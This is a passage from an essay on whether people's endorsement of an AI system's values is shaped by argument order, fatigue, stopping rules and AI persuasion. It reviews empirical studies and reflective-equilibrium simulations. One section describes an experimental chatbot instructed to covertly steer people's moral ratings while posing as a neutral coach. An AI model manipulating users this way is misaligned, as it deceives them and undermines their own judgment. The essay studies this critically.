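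Debate offers a remedy because the opposing side can raise what the first speaker left out. If a consideration would move the judge, one side or the other has a reason to mention it. This is a good answer to the worry that a speaker will hide one decisive fact. A critique from a single AI system doesn't provide this protection.

The remedy works less well when many small considerations add up to a strong case. Suppose the principle's supporter has two considerations that each move the judge 12 points toward it, and its opponent has ten that each move the judge 3 points away. Together they come to 24 points in favor and 30 against. If each side has time for only two, the judge hears 24 points in favor and 6 against. The opponent could have raised any of the other eight, but only by dropping one of equal weight.

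Debaters also can't raise considerations they don't know about. If an opening argument about self-determination keeps the judge from remembering how a relative reacted to bad news, the opposing debater can describe distressed patients in general but can't supply that memory.

A judge who hears every argument may still not give each one the weight it would have had on its own. Holyoak and Simon's students could look back at all twelve arguments while deciding, but their ratings still shifted toward one side. They had no live opponent, though, who could have told them that they had started to underrate an argument. Horne and colleagues' participants had no opponent either. Someone defending the principle could have told them that "whatever means necessary" was never meant to include killing a patient for organs. Repeating that second experiment with this reply added would show how much of the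 lost agreement an opposing speaker can win back.

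## How fatigue, length and the stopping point change verdicts

A judge of the prognosis principle who has read twenty speeches may answer differently from one who has read four. The judge who read twenty may be tired and think less carefully, or may have forgotten some of the early speeches. The debate may also have stopped when one side was ahead.

A tired judge would probably try to save effort, and might stick with the status quo, give their usual answer, or rely on a simple cue such as which debater sounds more confident. A judge who forgets earlier arguments favors the last speaker, even if they aren't tired. Stopping the debate favors whichever side is ahead at that point, so when it stops can change the verdict even if the judge is alert and remembers everything.

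A simple model shows how a judge's forgetting could matter more in longer debates. Suppose two equally good debaters alternate, and each new speech reduces the weight of every earlier one by a tenth. After two speeches, the second debater is ahead by 0.1 of a speech. After twenty, the lead grows to 0.46. Letting the judge reread the transcript should reduce this advantage, but it also gives a tired judge more work.

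### The parole study

The best-known evidence on tired decision-makers comes from parole hearings in Israel. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analyzed 1,112 rulings that eight experienced judges made over 50 days. They heard 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, and took two food breaks that split the day into three sessions. About 65% of prisoners got what they asked for at the start of a session, but the rate fell to almost zero by the end and returned to about 65% after the break.

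Danziger and colleagues suggest that repeated decisions tire judges, who then choose the easier option of leaving things as they are. Refusals did seem to be easier, since they took 5.2 minutes on average, compared with 7.4 for favorable rulings, and their written verdicts were about half as long. When the analysis included both the number of cases and the minutes since the break, only the number of cases predicted the rulings. This hints that making decisions matters more than the passing of time, but the two rise together, so their effects are hard to separate.

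Nobody measured how tired the judges were. A break provides food and perhaps a better mood as well as rest, so the study can't show which of these made the difference.

### Case order and scheduling

Critics doubted that tiredness could have such a large effect. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, calculates that the drop equals 1.96 standard deviations, more than twice the usual threshold for a large effect. He also summarizes an earlier objection by Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), who interviewed people involved in the hearings and concluded that the order of cases wasn't random. Prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in a session, and they were less likely to get parole. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained when they took lawyers into account, but Glöckner points out that they didn't report whether it was as steep.

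Glöckner's own explanation doesn't depend on fatigue. He simulated a perfectly consistent judge who has an hour for each session and doesn't start a case that looks too long to finish. Because favorable rulings take longer, the judge is more likely to postpone cases that would succeed. With five minutes left, there is still time for 46% of the cases that would be refused, but only 12% of those that would be approved. Given an overall approval rate of 36%, only about 13% of the cases that still fit would be approved. The postponed cases come first in the next session and raise its approval rate.

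The simulated approval rate started at about 45% and fell almost to zero. This closely resembles the real pattern, but it doesn't explain why the real sessions started at 65%, especially first thing in the morning. The simulation also assumes that judges can guess how long the next case will take, perhaps from the amount of paperwork, but Danziger and colleagues say the judges knew nothing about upcoming cases. When Glöckner removed this foresight, the drop was only about 15 points. That drop arose because he, like Danziger and colleagues, left out the last 5% of cases in each session, which tended to remove long, favorable ones. He concludes that scheduling explains only part of the decline.

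Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) collected new data on 804 rulings from the same setting for *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*. Two of the four had worked on the original study. In the new data, approval fell from about 60% to about 30%. Prisoners who appeared later were again less likely to have a lawyer, but the decline remained after the researchers weighted the cases to remove this difference. It was smaller but still present when they left out the last three cases in each session, where Glöckner's explanation should matter most.

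The effect of position therefore seems real, but much smaller than the original figures suggested. Its cause is still uncertain, and its direction may vary between settings. Meier and colleagues mention research by Plonsky and colleagues which found that asylum judges were less likely to approve earlier applicants.

### Voters, bank staff and nurses

Voting on a ballot proposition is closer to ratifying a principle than a parole hearing is, because voters say yes or no to something new. In *Ballot Position, Choice Fatigue, and Voter Behaviour*, Augenblick and Nicholson (2016) compared votes on the same contest, which appears further down the ballot in places with more local issues. Voters who had faced more decisions were more likely to abstain, vote for the status quo, or choose the first-listed candidate. Augenblick and Nicholson estimate that 6% of the propositions in their data failed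 because of this fatigue.

Some studies of office work also report fatigue effects. *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* examines bank credit officers and argues that neither objection to the parole study applies to them, because software assigned their cases in sequence. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* describes an analysis of 605,835 earnings forecasts, in which financial analysts who issued many forecasts in a day became less accurate and relied more on rules of thumb.

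But a large and unusually careful test found no such effect. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, studied 231,076 calls to 174 nurses on a Swedish medical advice line. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis before they had access to the data. This matters because almost any change during a working day can look like fatigue if researchers choose what counts as fatigue afterwards.

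Andersson and colleagues based their predictions on an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of more information against the effort of processing it. Tiredness makes processing harder, so people process less information and rely more on what they already expect. A tired nurse should therefore be more likely to give a caller the urgency rating she usually gives for that type of problem. The researchers also expected tired nurses to give higher ratings overall, because sending someone to a doctor is safer than asking more questions.

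Researchers compared nurses who were taking calls from the same pool of patients on the same afternoons. Nurses on the morning shift had worked for 6.5 hours on average and handled about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had worked for 0.6 hours and handled about four. The two groups gave nearly the same ratings. A comparison of calls before and after a break also showed no sign of a fatigue effect. In each of the four main tests, the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted effect.

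Someone could easily have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same data. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8 a.m. and 19.3% at around 6 p.m. Andersson and colleagues think this is probably because people call about different problems at different times, for instance when local clinics have closed. Two of them had earlier worked on *The effect of decision fatigue on surgeons' clinical decision making* (Persson, Barrafrem and colleagues, 2019), in which surgeons scheduled operations for about 40% of the first patients in a half-day shift and about 20% of the last.

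The Swedish result may not apply to every kind of judgment. Software guided the nurses through each call, which might have kept them from becoming less careful when tired. Andersson and colleagues also inferred tiredness from hours and calls instead of asking the nurses how they felt.

### Ego depletion

Danziger and colleagues drew on research into ego depletion, the idea that self-control uses up a limited mental resource. Large replications have found little or no effect. Glöckner cites one by 23 laboratories with 2,142 participants. People who had just exerted self-control did only 0.04 standard deviations worse on the next task, a difference that could be due to chance.

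Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, repeated the exercise with 36 laboratories and 3,531 participants. The effect was 0.06 standard deviations, which again could be due to chance. It seemed larger among people who reported more fatigue, but this came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs a separate test.

These replications undermine the main explanation for why a few decisions in a row would change verdicts as drastically as the parole study suggested. People may still judge worse after a long day than in the morning, because real work may be more tiring than a laboratory task. Tiredness probably changes some verdicts, but a designer has little reason to expect anything like a fall from 65% to zero.

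It's also unclear which verdict a tired judge would favor on the prognosis principle. Rejecting it would keep the AI system's existing values, so by analogy with parole and ballots, fatigue should produce more rejections. But people who rate moral principles agree with nearly all of them, so agreeing may take the least effort.

None of these fatigue studies asked people to judge values or evaluate arguments from AI systems. AI debate experiments could provide some evidence if they reported results by session. Rahman and colleagues' participants, for example, completed about 13 sessions each. With the topics in random order, researchers could check whether people changed their minds less often, or sided more often with the last speaker, in later sessions.

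### Stopping when one side is ahead

The decision about when to stop can produce path dependence in a judge who never gets tired or forgets anything. Suppose the judge gives three of the considerations about the prognosis principle these weights:

- Patients can decide how to spend their remaining time: +2.
- Advisers who hold back bad news lose trust: +1.
- The news causes some patients severe distress: −3.

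The family's interests support both sides, so the judge gives them no weight. The judge adds up the weights as the arguments arrive, then stops and gives a verdict once the total reaches 2 in either direction. This condition for ending the argument is called a stopping rule.

| What the judge hears before stopping | Total | Verdict | Number of orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-determination | +2 | Endorses | 2 |
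| Trust, then self-determination | +3 | Endorses | 1 |
| Trust, then distress | −2 | Rejects | 1 |
| Distress | −3 | Rejects | 2 |

The judge endorses the principle in three of the six possible orders and rejects it in the other three. The arguments' weights are the same in every order and sum to zero, so a judge who always heard all three would be evenly balanced and show no order effect.

A more cautious judge does better. If the total has to reach 3, the judge endorses in two orders, rejects in two, and hears every argument in the remaining two. If it has to reach 4, the judge always hears every argument. But the judge doesn't know beforehand how large the remaining arguments will be, so they can't tell which threshold is high enough.

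Having more arguments doesn't remove the problem. Suppose there are ten on each side, all with a weight of 1, in random order, and a judge stops as soon as either side leads by three. The twenty arguments cancel out exactly, but in 79% of the possible orders one side gets three ahead at some point by chance, and the judge reaches a verdict. Half of these verdicts are endorsements and half are rejections.

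Stopping early can still be sensible. On a factual question, an ideal Bayesian reasoner who stops once one answer is at least 90% likely will be right at least 90% of the time. Two such reasoners may stop at different answers, but each knows how much confidence the evidence supports. The judge of the prognosis principle doesn't know this, because +2 measures how much self-determination matters to them, not how likely they are to still endorse the principle after hearing about distress.

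Debate offers some protection if the debaters decide when to stop, as in Irving and colleagues' holiday example. After a strong opening about self-determination, the debater opposing the principle would still want to mention distress, and the judge would have to listen. The protection disappears if the judge can end the debate as soon as they feel convinced, or if time runs out before the opponent mentions distress.

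### Breaks, short sessions and fixed lengths

Simple precautions may reduce these problems. Breaks let the judge rest, and short sessions leave less to forget. A fixed number of speeches prevents anyone from stopping when their side is ahead. In the three-argument example, a fixed length removes path dependence if it leaves room for all three arguments.

But whoever fixes the length in advance can change the likely verdict, even unintentionally. In the same example, suppose the arguments come in random order and the judge must answer after a set number of them. After one argument, the total favors the principle in four of the six possible orders. After two, it favors the principle in only two, and after all three it is zero. With real moral questions, nobody has a complete list of considerations, so there is no obvious length at which the judge has heard everything.

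Breaks can also make forgetting worse, since spacing out the messages in Chong and Druckman's experiments favored the latest one. An overnight break might let a tired judge recover but also increase the influence of whoever speaks the next morning. It also gives the judge time to form an interim opinion that can affect their response to later arguments.

A fixed length controls when the judge answers, but the judge may decide earlier. A judge who must read six speeches might make up their mind after the second and skim the rest. If the first two were about self-determination and trust, this judge would endorse the prognosis principle after only skimming the speech about distress.

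## Whether the changes last and whether people notice them

A debate may change only a judge's verdict on the prognosis principle, or it may also change the judge's values. Testing for a change in values requires following up later, ideally with new cases. Several teams have now run part of such a test with AI systems that discuss morality.

### The Hong Kong experiment

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). The acts were everyday wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly. After each rating, the participant talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. The chatbot tried to change the rating for four of the acts, and chatted about something unrelated to morality,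 such as cats and dogs, for the other four. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts again.

The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5, for strictness if it was below 5, and for one of the two at random if it was exactly 5.

| What the chatbot did | People | First rating | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
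| Argued for strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Discussed something else | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues report a shift toward leniency of 0.83 standard deviations just after the talk and 1.05 two weeks later. For strictness, they report 1.58 just after the talk, but the figure for two weeks later is 2.07 in the abstract and 2.27 in the main text. These figures look too high, because dividing the average changes by the usual measure of spread gives about 0.6 and 0.7 for leniency, and 0.95 at both times for strictness. Teng and colleagues also say the effects grew over the two weeks, but the difference between the last two ratings could be due to chance.

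Because the first rating set the direction of the argument, regression to the mean could look like successful persuasion in both directions. Someone who gives an unusually high rating by chance will probably give a lower one next time, even if nobody argues with them. To test for this, Teng and colleagues looked separately at the comparison acts that people had first rated above 5 and below 5. Neither set changed reliably within the session, so regression doesn't explain the immediate shifts. But ratings of the high-rated comparison acts fell over the next two weeks without any argument, so some of the lasting shift toward leniency would probably have happened anyway. Teng and colleagues don't report how the whole two-week change compares with the change for similarly rated acts that nobody discussed.

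The chatbot also nearly always pushed people toward the middle of the scale. A balanced conversation might have the same effect, if people who strongly condemn an act hear an excuse for it and people who see little wrong with it hear about the harm. The comparison chats can't rule this out because the act never came up in them. A chatbot that discussed the act without trying to change people's ratings would have been a better comparison.

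Despite the title, it isn't clear that anyone's values changed. Participants rated the same eight acts each time, so the experiment couldn't show whether the shift spread to other cases. A person who had come to care less about favoritism would presumably want milder punishment for it, but arguments for leniency had no reliable effect on how much punishment participants said wrongdoers deserved. Arguments for strictness had a reliable effect only at the two-week follow-up.

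### Arguing from rules or from consequences

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to measure something broader than opinions about particular acts. They set up one version of GPT-4o to argue from deontology, the view that morality consists in following rules, such as a rule against killing. A second version argued from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall results.

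In the first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, each person was randomly assigned to one of the chatbots and discussed every dilemma with it before judging again. Two weeks after that, they judged the same dilemmas alone.

In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act would do more good than harm, and in the other half it wouldn't. Comparing the two halves gives each person two scores. If someone rejects 60% of the acts that would do more good than harm and 90% of the others, their utilitarian score is the difference, 0.3, which estimates how often they judge by the outcome. Their deontological score is 0.6 / (1 − 0.3), or about 0.86, which estimates how often they reject harm when they don't judge by the outcome.

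Each chatbot raised the score that matched its arguments and left the other roughly unchanged. Just after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their deontological scores and 0.98 in their utilitarian scores. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues describe this as "only slight decay", although the deontological difference had shrunk by about 40%.

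This is stronger evidence of a lasting effect than the Hong Kong ratings. Regression to the mean should affect both groups equally, so it can't explain why they moved apart. But some participants may simply have remembered the answers they gave after talking with the chatbot, and 34 of the original 160 didn't complete all three sessions.

A second study, with 274 Americans, tested whether the shift spread to other questions. One group judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Afterwards everyone rated 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not discussed, including compulsory vaccination and a ban on most private gun ownership. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the deontological chatbot, by raising people's deontological scores, lowered their agreement with 10 of the policies by roughly 0.2 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. The utilitarian chatbot had no such effect.

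That estimate depends partly on a correlation. Lyu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to chatbots, but deontological scores within each group weren't random, and people with high scores may dislike new policies for other reasons. Participants also rated the policies in the same session, so the study didn't test whether the effect on new questions lasted. It therefore provides good evidence that the shift lasted on familiar dilemmas and weaker evidence that it spread to new questions.

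### One-sided arguments and immediate reversals

In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) measured how often a single argument reverses a moral judgment. They tested 56 people aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83 in Japan. Each participant judged the Switch case and a footbridge version of the Push case. They then watched a recording of ChatGPT arguing against their answers, read the argument aloud and judged again.

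In the switch case, 32% of people changed sides, and in the footbridge case 37% did. The rates were 39% and 41% for older adults, compared with 23% and 32% for younger ones, though this age difference could be due to chance. In the footbridge case, older adults who changed sides had lower scores on most of the cognitive tests than those who didn't. People were also more likely to change sides if they had found the judgment difficult. Trust in AI made no reliable difference.

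Some of the people who changed sides in Tamura and colleagues' study might have done so without an argument. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's retest, 14% did so after about a week. Tamura and colleagues had no comparison group that answered twice without seeing an argument, and since their six-point scale had no midpoint, a move from 3 to 4 counted as a reversal. They also measured final judgments right after the argument, so nobody knows how many of the reversals lasted.

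People who change their answer may only be going along with the speaker. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) tested for this with 165 people in Russia, who answered 18 moral dilemmas aloud and in writing. One group first heard several people, who were actors, agree on answers that went against common moral opinion. Two other groups heard such answers from what they thought was an AI system but was actually a person playing recordings in a robotic voice. For one of these groups, the supposed AI added a sentence or two of reasoning. A control group answered without any influence.

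On an index where lower scores mean more conformity, the average was 1.12 with the human majority, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that didn't. The gap between the majority and the AI that gave reasons could be due to chance. But 56% of spoken answers from people who faced the human majority differed from their written ones, compared with 2.6% from those who heard the AI's reasons. Venerina and colleagues infer that the AI's reasons changed people's minds. That may be right, but the mismatch was even rarer (0.8%) with the AI that gave no reasons and had less influence. People may just feel no need to hide their disagreement with a machine. Venerina and colleagues didn't question anyone again later.

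### What carries over to honest debate

Nearly all of these systems argued for one side or pushed people in a chosen direction. The two studies with follow-ups suggest that an AI system can change moral judgments and that the changes can last at least two weeks. They don't show that balanced argument has the same effect. Tamura and colleagues prepared ChatGPT arguments for both sides of each dilemma, and a person who heard both might have kept their original view. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), groups discussed moral dilemmas with AI teammates that had different personas. Few people changed their decisions, and the changes depended mainly on their initial positions.

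Still, the Hong Kong chatbot's method should worry someone designing an honest procedure. Teng and colleagues instructed it to speak as a neutral and empathetic coach and never reveal which way it was pushing. They told it to make people stricter by raising matters such as foreseeable harm, irreversible consequences and the duties that come with a role, or more lenient by raising the wrongdoer's motives, the pressure they were under and the chance of repairing the damage. It was to do this mostly by asking questions and drawing comparisons.

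These instructions don't fit the definition of honest argument, but every point raised could have been true and relevant. A well-meaning facilitator also has to choose which considerations to raise. They might ask about patients' distress out of kindness, in the same words a manipulator would use to get a refusal.

Honest choices differ in that they needn't all push judges the same way. If a facilitator's choice of questions varied at random, some judges would move toward the principle and others away from it, and the average might not change. But an AI system that talks with every judge may have consistent tendencies, such as asking about harm first, which could shift most of them in the same direction without anyone intending it.

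### Defending an answer one never gave

A debate may change a judge's mind without the judge noticing. Experiments on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has altered their answer, suggest this.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park how far they agreed with 12 moral statements, on a scale from 1 to 9. The clipboard was rigged so that when participants turned back to the first page, a slip of paper stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed reversed versions of some statements. A person who had agreed that the government should not monitor e-mail to fight crime now appeared to have agreed that it should. The experimenter asked participants to read out and explain two altered answers and one unaltered answer.

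Participants caught 47% of the reversals, even counting those they mentioned only when the experimenter later asked whether anything had seemed odd, and 69% of people accepted at least one reversed answer. Three raters who didn't know people's original answers read transcripts of the explanations and agreed that 53% of participants had argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once. People missed nearly a third of the reversals even when they had chosen 1 or 9, which suggested a strong view. Choice blindness also affects the training of AI systems. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that people who gave feedback for this purpose didn't notice when experimenters swapped their preferences.

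Hall and colleagues explained the trick to participants straight away, so they couldn't tell whether the new positions would have lasted. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, waited a week. In two experiments, with 140 and 232 people, a tablet secretly moved two of each person's answers about political issues to the other side of the scale. Participants accepted about half of the altered answers. The table shows how often people later took the side opposite to their original answer, with the first experiment's figure before the second's.

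| What happened to the original answer | Opposite side minutes later | Opposite side a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Altered, and the person accepted it | 73%, 67% | 41%, 47% |
| Altered, and the person corrected it | 10%, 6% | 10%, 8% |
| Not altered | 11%, 13% | 12%, 17% |

People had been less confident about the altered answers they accepted, so those answers might have been easier to change. Comparing all the altered answers with all the unaltered ones is a fairer test, because the answers to alter were chosen at random. On a 100-point scale, altering an answer moved the person's later view by 12 or 13 points within minutes. After a week, the shift was about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second. The effect may depend on the topic. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) used choices between faces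 and found no effect after a week.

Half of Strandberg and colleagues' participants also had to give reasons for the answers on the screen. Those who accepted an altered answer and explained it moved about 10 points further toward it than those who only confirmed it, and a difference remained a week later. The researchers suggest that people talked themselves into the new position. The evidence for this is less solid than it looks, because the people who accepted an altered answer while explaining it may have differed from those who accepted one without explaining. Across all altered answers, giving reasons added only about 3 points, which could be due to chance. If the researchers' explanation is right, though, asking a judge to justify a verdict immediately after reaching it would help it last, whichever route had led to it.

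Participants gave fluent and apparently sincere explanations, but the reasons they gave could not have produced their original answers. This makes the experiments relevant even though an honest debate wouldn't lie to judges about their earlier answers.

### What a sincere account of reasons leaves out

Teng and colleagues never directly asked participants whether they had noticed the steering. They concluded that participants hadn't, since participants rated both chatbots as about equally likable and convincing, but a person can like a speaker who is obviously trying to persuade them.

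Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, showed people a trolley dilemma with an answer from ChatGPT that argued for or against sacrificing one person to save five. Of 1,851 participants, they analyzed the 767 who could correctly say who had advised them and what the advice was. The advice changed people's judgments by about as much when they knew it came from ChatGPT as when they thought it came from a human moral adviser. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, also found that ChatGPT's advice had about as much influence as an expert's, though it didn't affect every decision.

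In Krügel and colleagues' experiment, 80% of people said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. Many may have been right, but some must have been wrong, because the advice was assigned at random and the groups should have held about the same opinions without it. But when people reported what they would have thought without advice, those who had read arguments for the sacrifice still favored it more than those who had read arguments against it. Participants more readily saw the influence on others, and only 67% thought that other people would have judged the same way without advice.

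One person Venerina and colleagues interviewed admitted that the AI had given "something of a hint" but still felt that "the authorship was mine". That may well be true, since a person can consider a hint, find it convincing and make it their own, as happens when someone learns from an argument.

People have some insight into how they make choices. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people choose between options with several features, as someone does when picking a home to rent, and then describe how they had decided. Their descriptions often closely matched the process inferred from their choices.

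But even an accurate account of a judge's reasons would not show whether the order of the arguments mattered. A judge who heard about self-determination first might endorse the prognosis principle and explain that patients need time to plan. After hearing about distress first, the same judge might reject it and explain, just as accurately, that nobody can take the news back. Neither explanation would mention the order, because the judge doesn't regard it as a reason. To know whether the order made a difference, the judge would have to know what they would have concluded if they had heard the arguments in a different order.

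Comparing judges who took different routes through the arguments can reveal that the route affected their views, even if every judge sincerely denies it. Asking judges whether they approve of their new views can't replace this comparison, because they already hold those views when they answer.

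## Whether a path-dependent endorsement still speaks for the person

Suppose a comparison of routes shows that a judge who endorsed the prognosis principle would have rejected it if distress had come first. The judge is sincere and every speaker was honest. A developer still has to decide whether the endorsement counts as ratification, and there is a short argument that it doesn't:

1. The same person, given the same honest arguments, would endorse the principle on one route and reject it on another.
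2. The route is no reason for or against the principle.
3. So the endorsement alone doesn't show which verdict is the person's own.
4. Ratification has authority only if the verdict is the person's own.
5. So ratification lacks that authority here.

Here, authority means that the developer can treat the principle as one the judge has accepted rather than one somebody imposed. The final step doesn't quite follow, because a verdict could be the judge's own even if nothing shows that it is. But a developer who can't tell whose verdict it is has no grounds for claiming that people accept the principle.

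The argument applies only to judges who would have switched, and a developer usually can't identify them. In the earlier example, 62% of judges endorsed the principle with self-determination first, and between 14% and 52% of all judges would have endorsed it only in that order. So between 23% and 84% of the endorsements depended on the order. Judges also differ in how much the order affects them. A judge who would endorse the principle in 23 of the 24 possible orders clearly has a view, even though one order would change the answer, but a judge who would endorse it in only 13 hardly has a view at all.

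Rejections are as vulnerable to the order of arguments as endorsements are. If a judge says no after hearing about distress first, that is no better evidence of their own view than a yes from a judge who heard about self-determination first. Unlike an endorsement, though, a rejection leaves the AI system's values as they were.

### Would longer reflection give one answer?

Premise 1 might be true only because debates are short. Many philosophers think that what is good for a person depends on their idealized values, meaning what they would value after better information and reflection. Bernard Williams gave the example of someone who wants to drink what is in a glass because they think it's gin, when it's petrol. If they were better informed, they wouldn't want the drink, and it seems right to go by that better-informed preference. If every honest route eventually led to the same idealized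 values, a longer procedure could eliminate path dependence.

Coherent extrapolated volition relies on a hope of this kind. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would fulfill his request without helping him. Yudkowsky proposes that a very powerful AI should work out what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they want to be, and had grown up further together. It should then act on the wishes that agree with one another.

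Yudkowsky knew that the calculation might not give a single answer, and named three things that could go wrong:

- Spread is unpredictability. A judge who endorses the prognosis principle in 13 orders and rejects it in 11 has a lot of it.
- Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would not want a banana if they got one but would complain if they didn't.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. At the far end, the person would find it incomprehensible.

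In 2008, during Yudkowsky's series of essays on metaethics, a commenter called Marcello objected that there was no reason to expect the extrapolation to be coherent. The order in which a person heard the arguments, and their mood at the time, could decide which arguments they came to trust. More thinking wouldn't necessarily undo this. If a judge comes to trust the argument from self-determination early on, they will use it to assess later arguments, so a small difference at the beginning could grow.

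One reply, already part of the 2004 proposal, is that an AI should act only where people's wishes cohere. When spread and muddle are too great, the AI is supposed to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down in a controlled way, rather than guess. Yudkowsky also wanted it to require much more agreement before doing something than before holding back. If there were an 80% chance that our distant future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

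Applied to ratification, this reply amounts to accepting premise 1 and doing nothing when it is true. That is sensible if doing nothing is neutral. But an AI adviser with no verdict on the prognosis principle still meets patients, and either tells them their prognosis or doesn't, so leaving the question open favors whatever the adviser already does. The reply also depends on how much coherence there is. Critics of the proposal suspect there is very little, in which case the AI would hardly ever act.

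The other reply is that incoherence may not be so bad. Imagine a thousand copies of a thoughtful person, living comfortably together for as long as they like and discussing what an AI should do. The AI acts once a large majority agree on a plan. Slightly different versions of this community might choose very different plans, but someone could accept that and still be glad to let a randomly chosen version decide, provided it ran honestly. Reflection can have many possible results without all of them being equally good, and some results, such as wanting to eat as many bricks as possible, would almost never occur.

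This is a good reply to despair, because path dependence on the prognosis principle is compatible with firm verdicts elsewhere. It is hard to imagine an honest route that would lead most judges to approve of an adviser that frightens healthy patients for money. But a random draw is attractive only when all the likely results are acceptable, and someone has to decide beforehand which ones are. And if chance picks one of two defensible verdicts, the developer can defend the result as reasonable but can't say that the judge's values required it.

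A more modest suggestion is to improve people's thinking only a little. Someone with ten times as much time to think and ten times as much information might move in a fairly definite direction, even if they have no definite endpoint. Their views would be like walkers entering a valley that looks smooth from a distance but has many small hollows at the bottom. Walkers from different sides would all go downhill but stop in different hollows. On this view, reflection would settle broad questions, such as whether patients' wishes matter, before more specific ones, such as what an adviser should do with a patient who has expressed no wish.

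Yudkowsky gives reasons for optimism in a later essay, *The Meaning of Right*. Human minds are alike, and people bring similar ideas of symmetry and simplicity to moral arguments. If three people find a pie, all of them will think of giving each person a third. Present disagreements might therefore shrink if people knew all the facts and had a million years to think, though Yudkowsky admits that they might not. A commenter on *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* denies that human values have any "single attractor" toward which reflection would draw them all.

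The similarity of people's minds is also a better reason to expect them to agree with each other than to expect any one person to reach the same verdict by every route. Three people who tend to favor whatever they hear first will agree if they hear the same argument first, and all three will reverse their verdicts if somebody changes the order.

### Simulations of reflective equilibrium

Philosophers have used simple models of reflective equilibrium to run reflection to its end several times, which nobody can do with a real person. *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025) describes a method in which a person starts with some initial views, tries to systematize them with a few principles, and then adjusts the views and principles to each other until they fit.

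Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned this description into a computer model. Its simulated thinker has a set of views and a theory, and gives every combination of the two a score:

score = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness.

Account measures how closely the theory's implications match the thinker's current views. Systematicity is higher when fewer principles imply more. Faithfulness measures how well the current views preserve the initial ones. The thinker chooses the best theory for its current views, then the best views for that theory, and repeats this until nothing changes. The process always stops, because there are only finitely many combinations and no step lowers the score.

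The worked examples use seven statements. Statement 1 implies 3, 4 and 5 and rules out 6. Statement 2 implies 5, 6 and 7 and rules out 4. So 1 and 2 can each serve as a principle, but nobody can consistently accept both. From three different starting points, the thinker ended with statement 1 as its only principle, the kind of convergence optimists hope for.

The fourth starting point accepts statements 3 to 7, which are consistent, but neither of the two principles, statements 1 and 2, covers them all. Adopting statement 1 means keeping 3, 4 and 5, reversing 6 and dropping 7. Adopting statement 2 means keeping 5, 6 and 7, reversing 4 and dropping 3. The two results have the same score, and chance decides which one the thinker reaches. If statement 1 were a principle about self-determination and statement 2 one about preventing distress, the same thinker could finish with either and have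 nothing left to correct.

Later simulations used the same model with different weights and covered 26,000 starting points on randomly generated topics, again with seven statements each. The thinker reached a full equilibrium, with the best possible score and a perfect fit between views and theory, from 13,621 of these starting points. Of those, 77% had only one such equilibrium and the other 23% had at least two.

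These figures probably understate how path-dependent reflection is, because the model has no equivalent of hearing one argument before another. The thinker sees every argument from the beginning and compares all the available theories or sets of views at each step, so one starting point can lead to two different endpoints only through a tie. Some path dependence remains even though this thinker never forgets, tires or favors the first speaker. Real moral questions involve far more than seven statements, and people can't compare every theory, so they have more opportunities to reach different conclusions.

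Different starting points on the same topic led to the same equilibrium less often. Among the 2,444 simulated pairs in which each starting point led to exactly one equilibrium, the two equilibria matched only 27% of the time. But reflection did bring views closer together, raising the share of pairs that someone could accept without contradiction from 7% at the start to 31% at the end. Another test tried every possible set of initial views on each of 30 topics. On a typical topic, about 870 starting points reached a full equilibrium, and they led to about 22 different end points.

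That is a large reduction, and it answers the objection that reflection can justify any view from any starting point. It would do little to reassure a developer who has a single principle to ratify. On all 30 topics, each statement appeared in at least one end point and its negation in another. A single set of initial views rarely led to both the acceptance and the rejection of every statement, but the verdict on the prognosis principle is path-dependent if that one statement can be either accepted or rejected from the same initial views.

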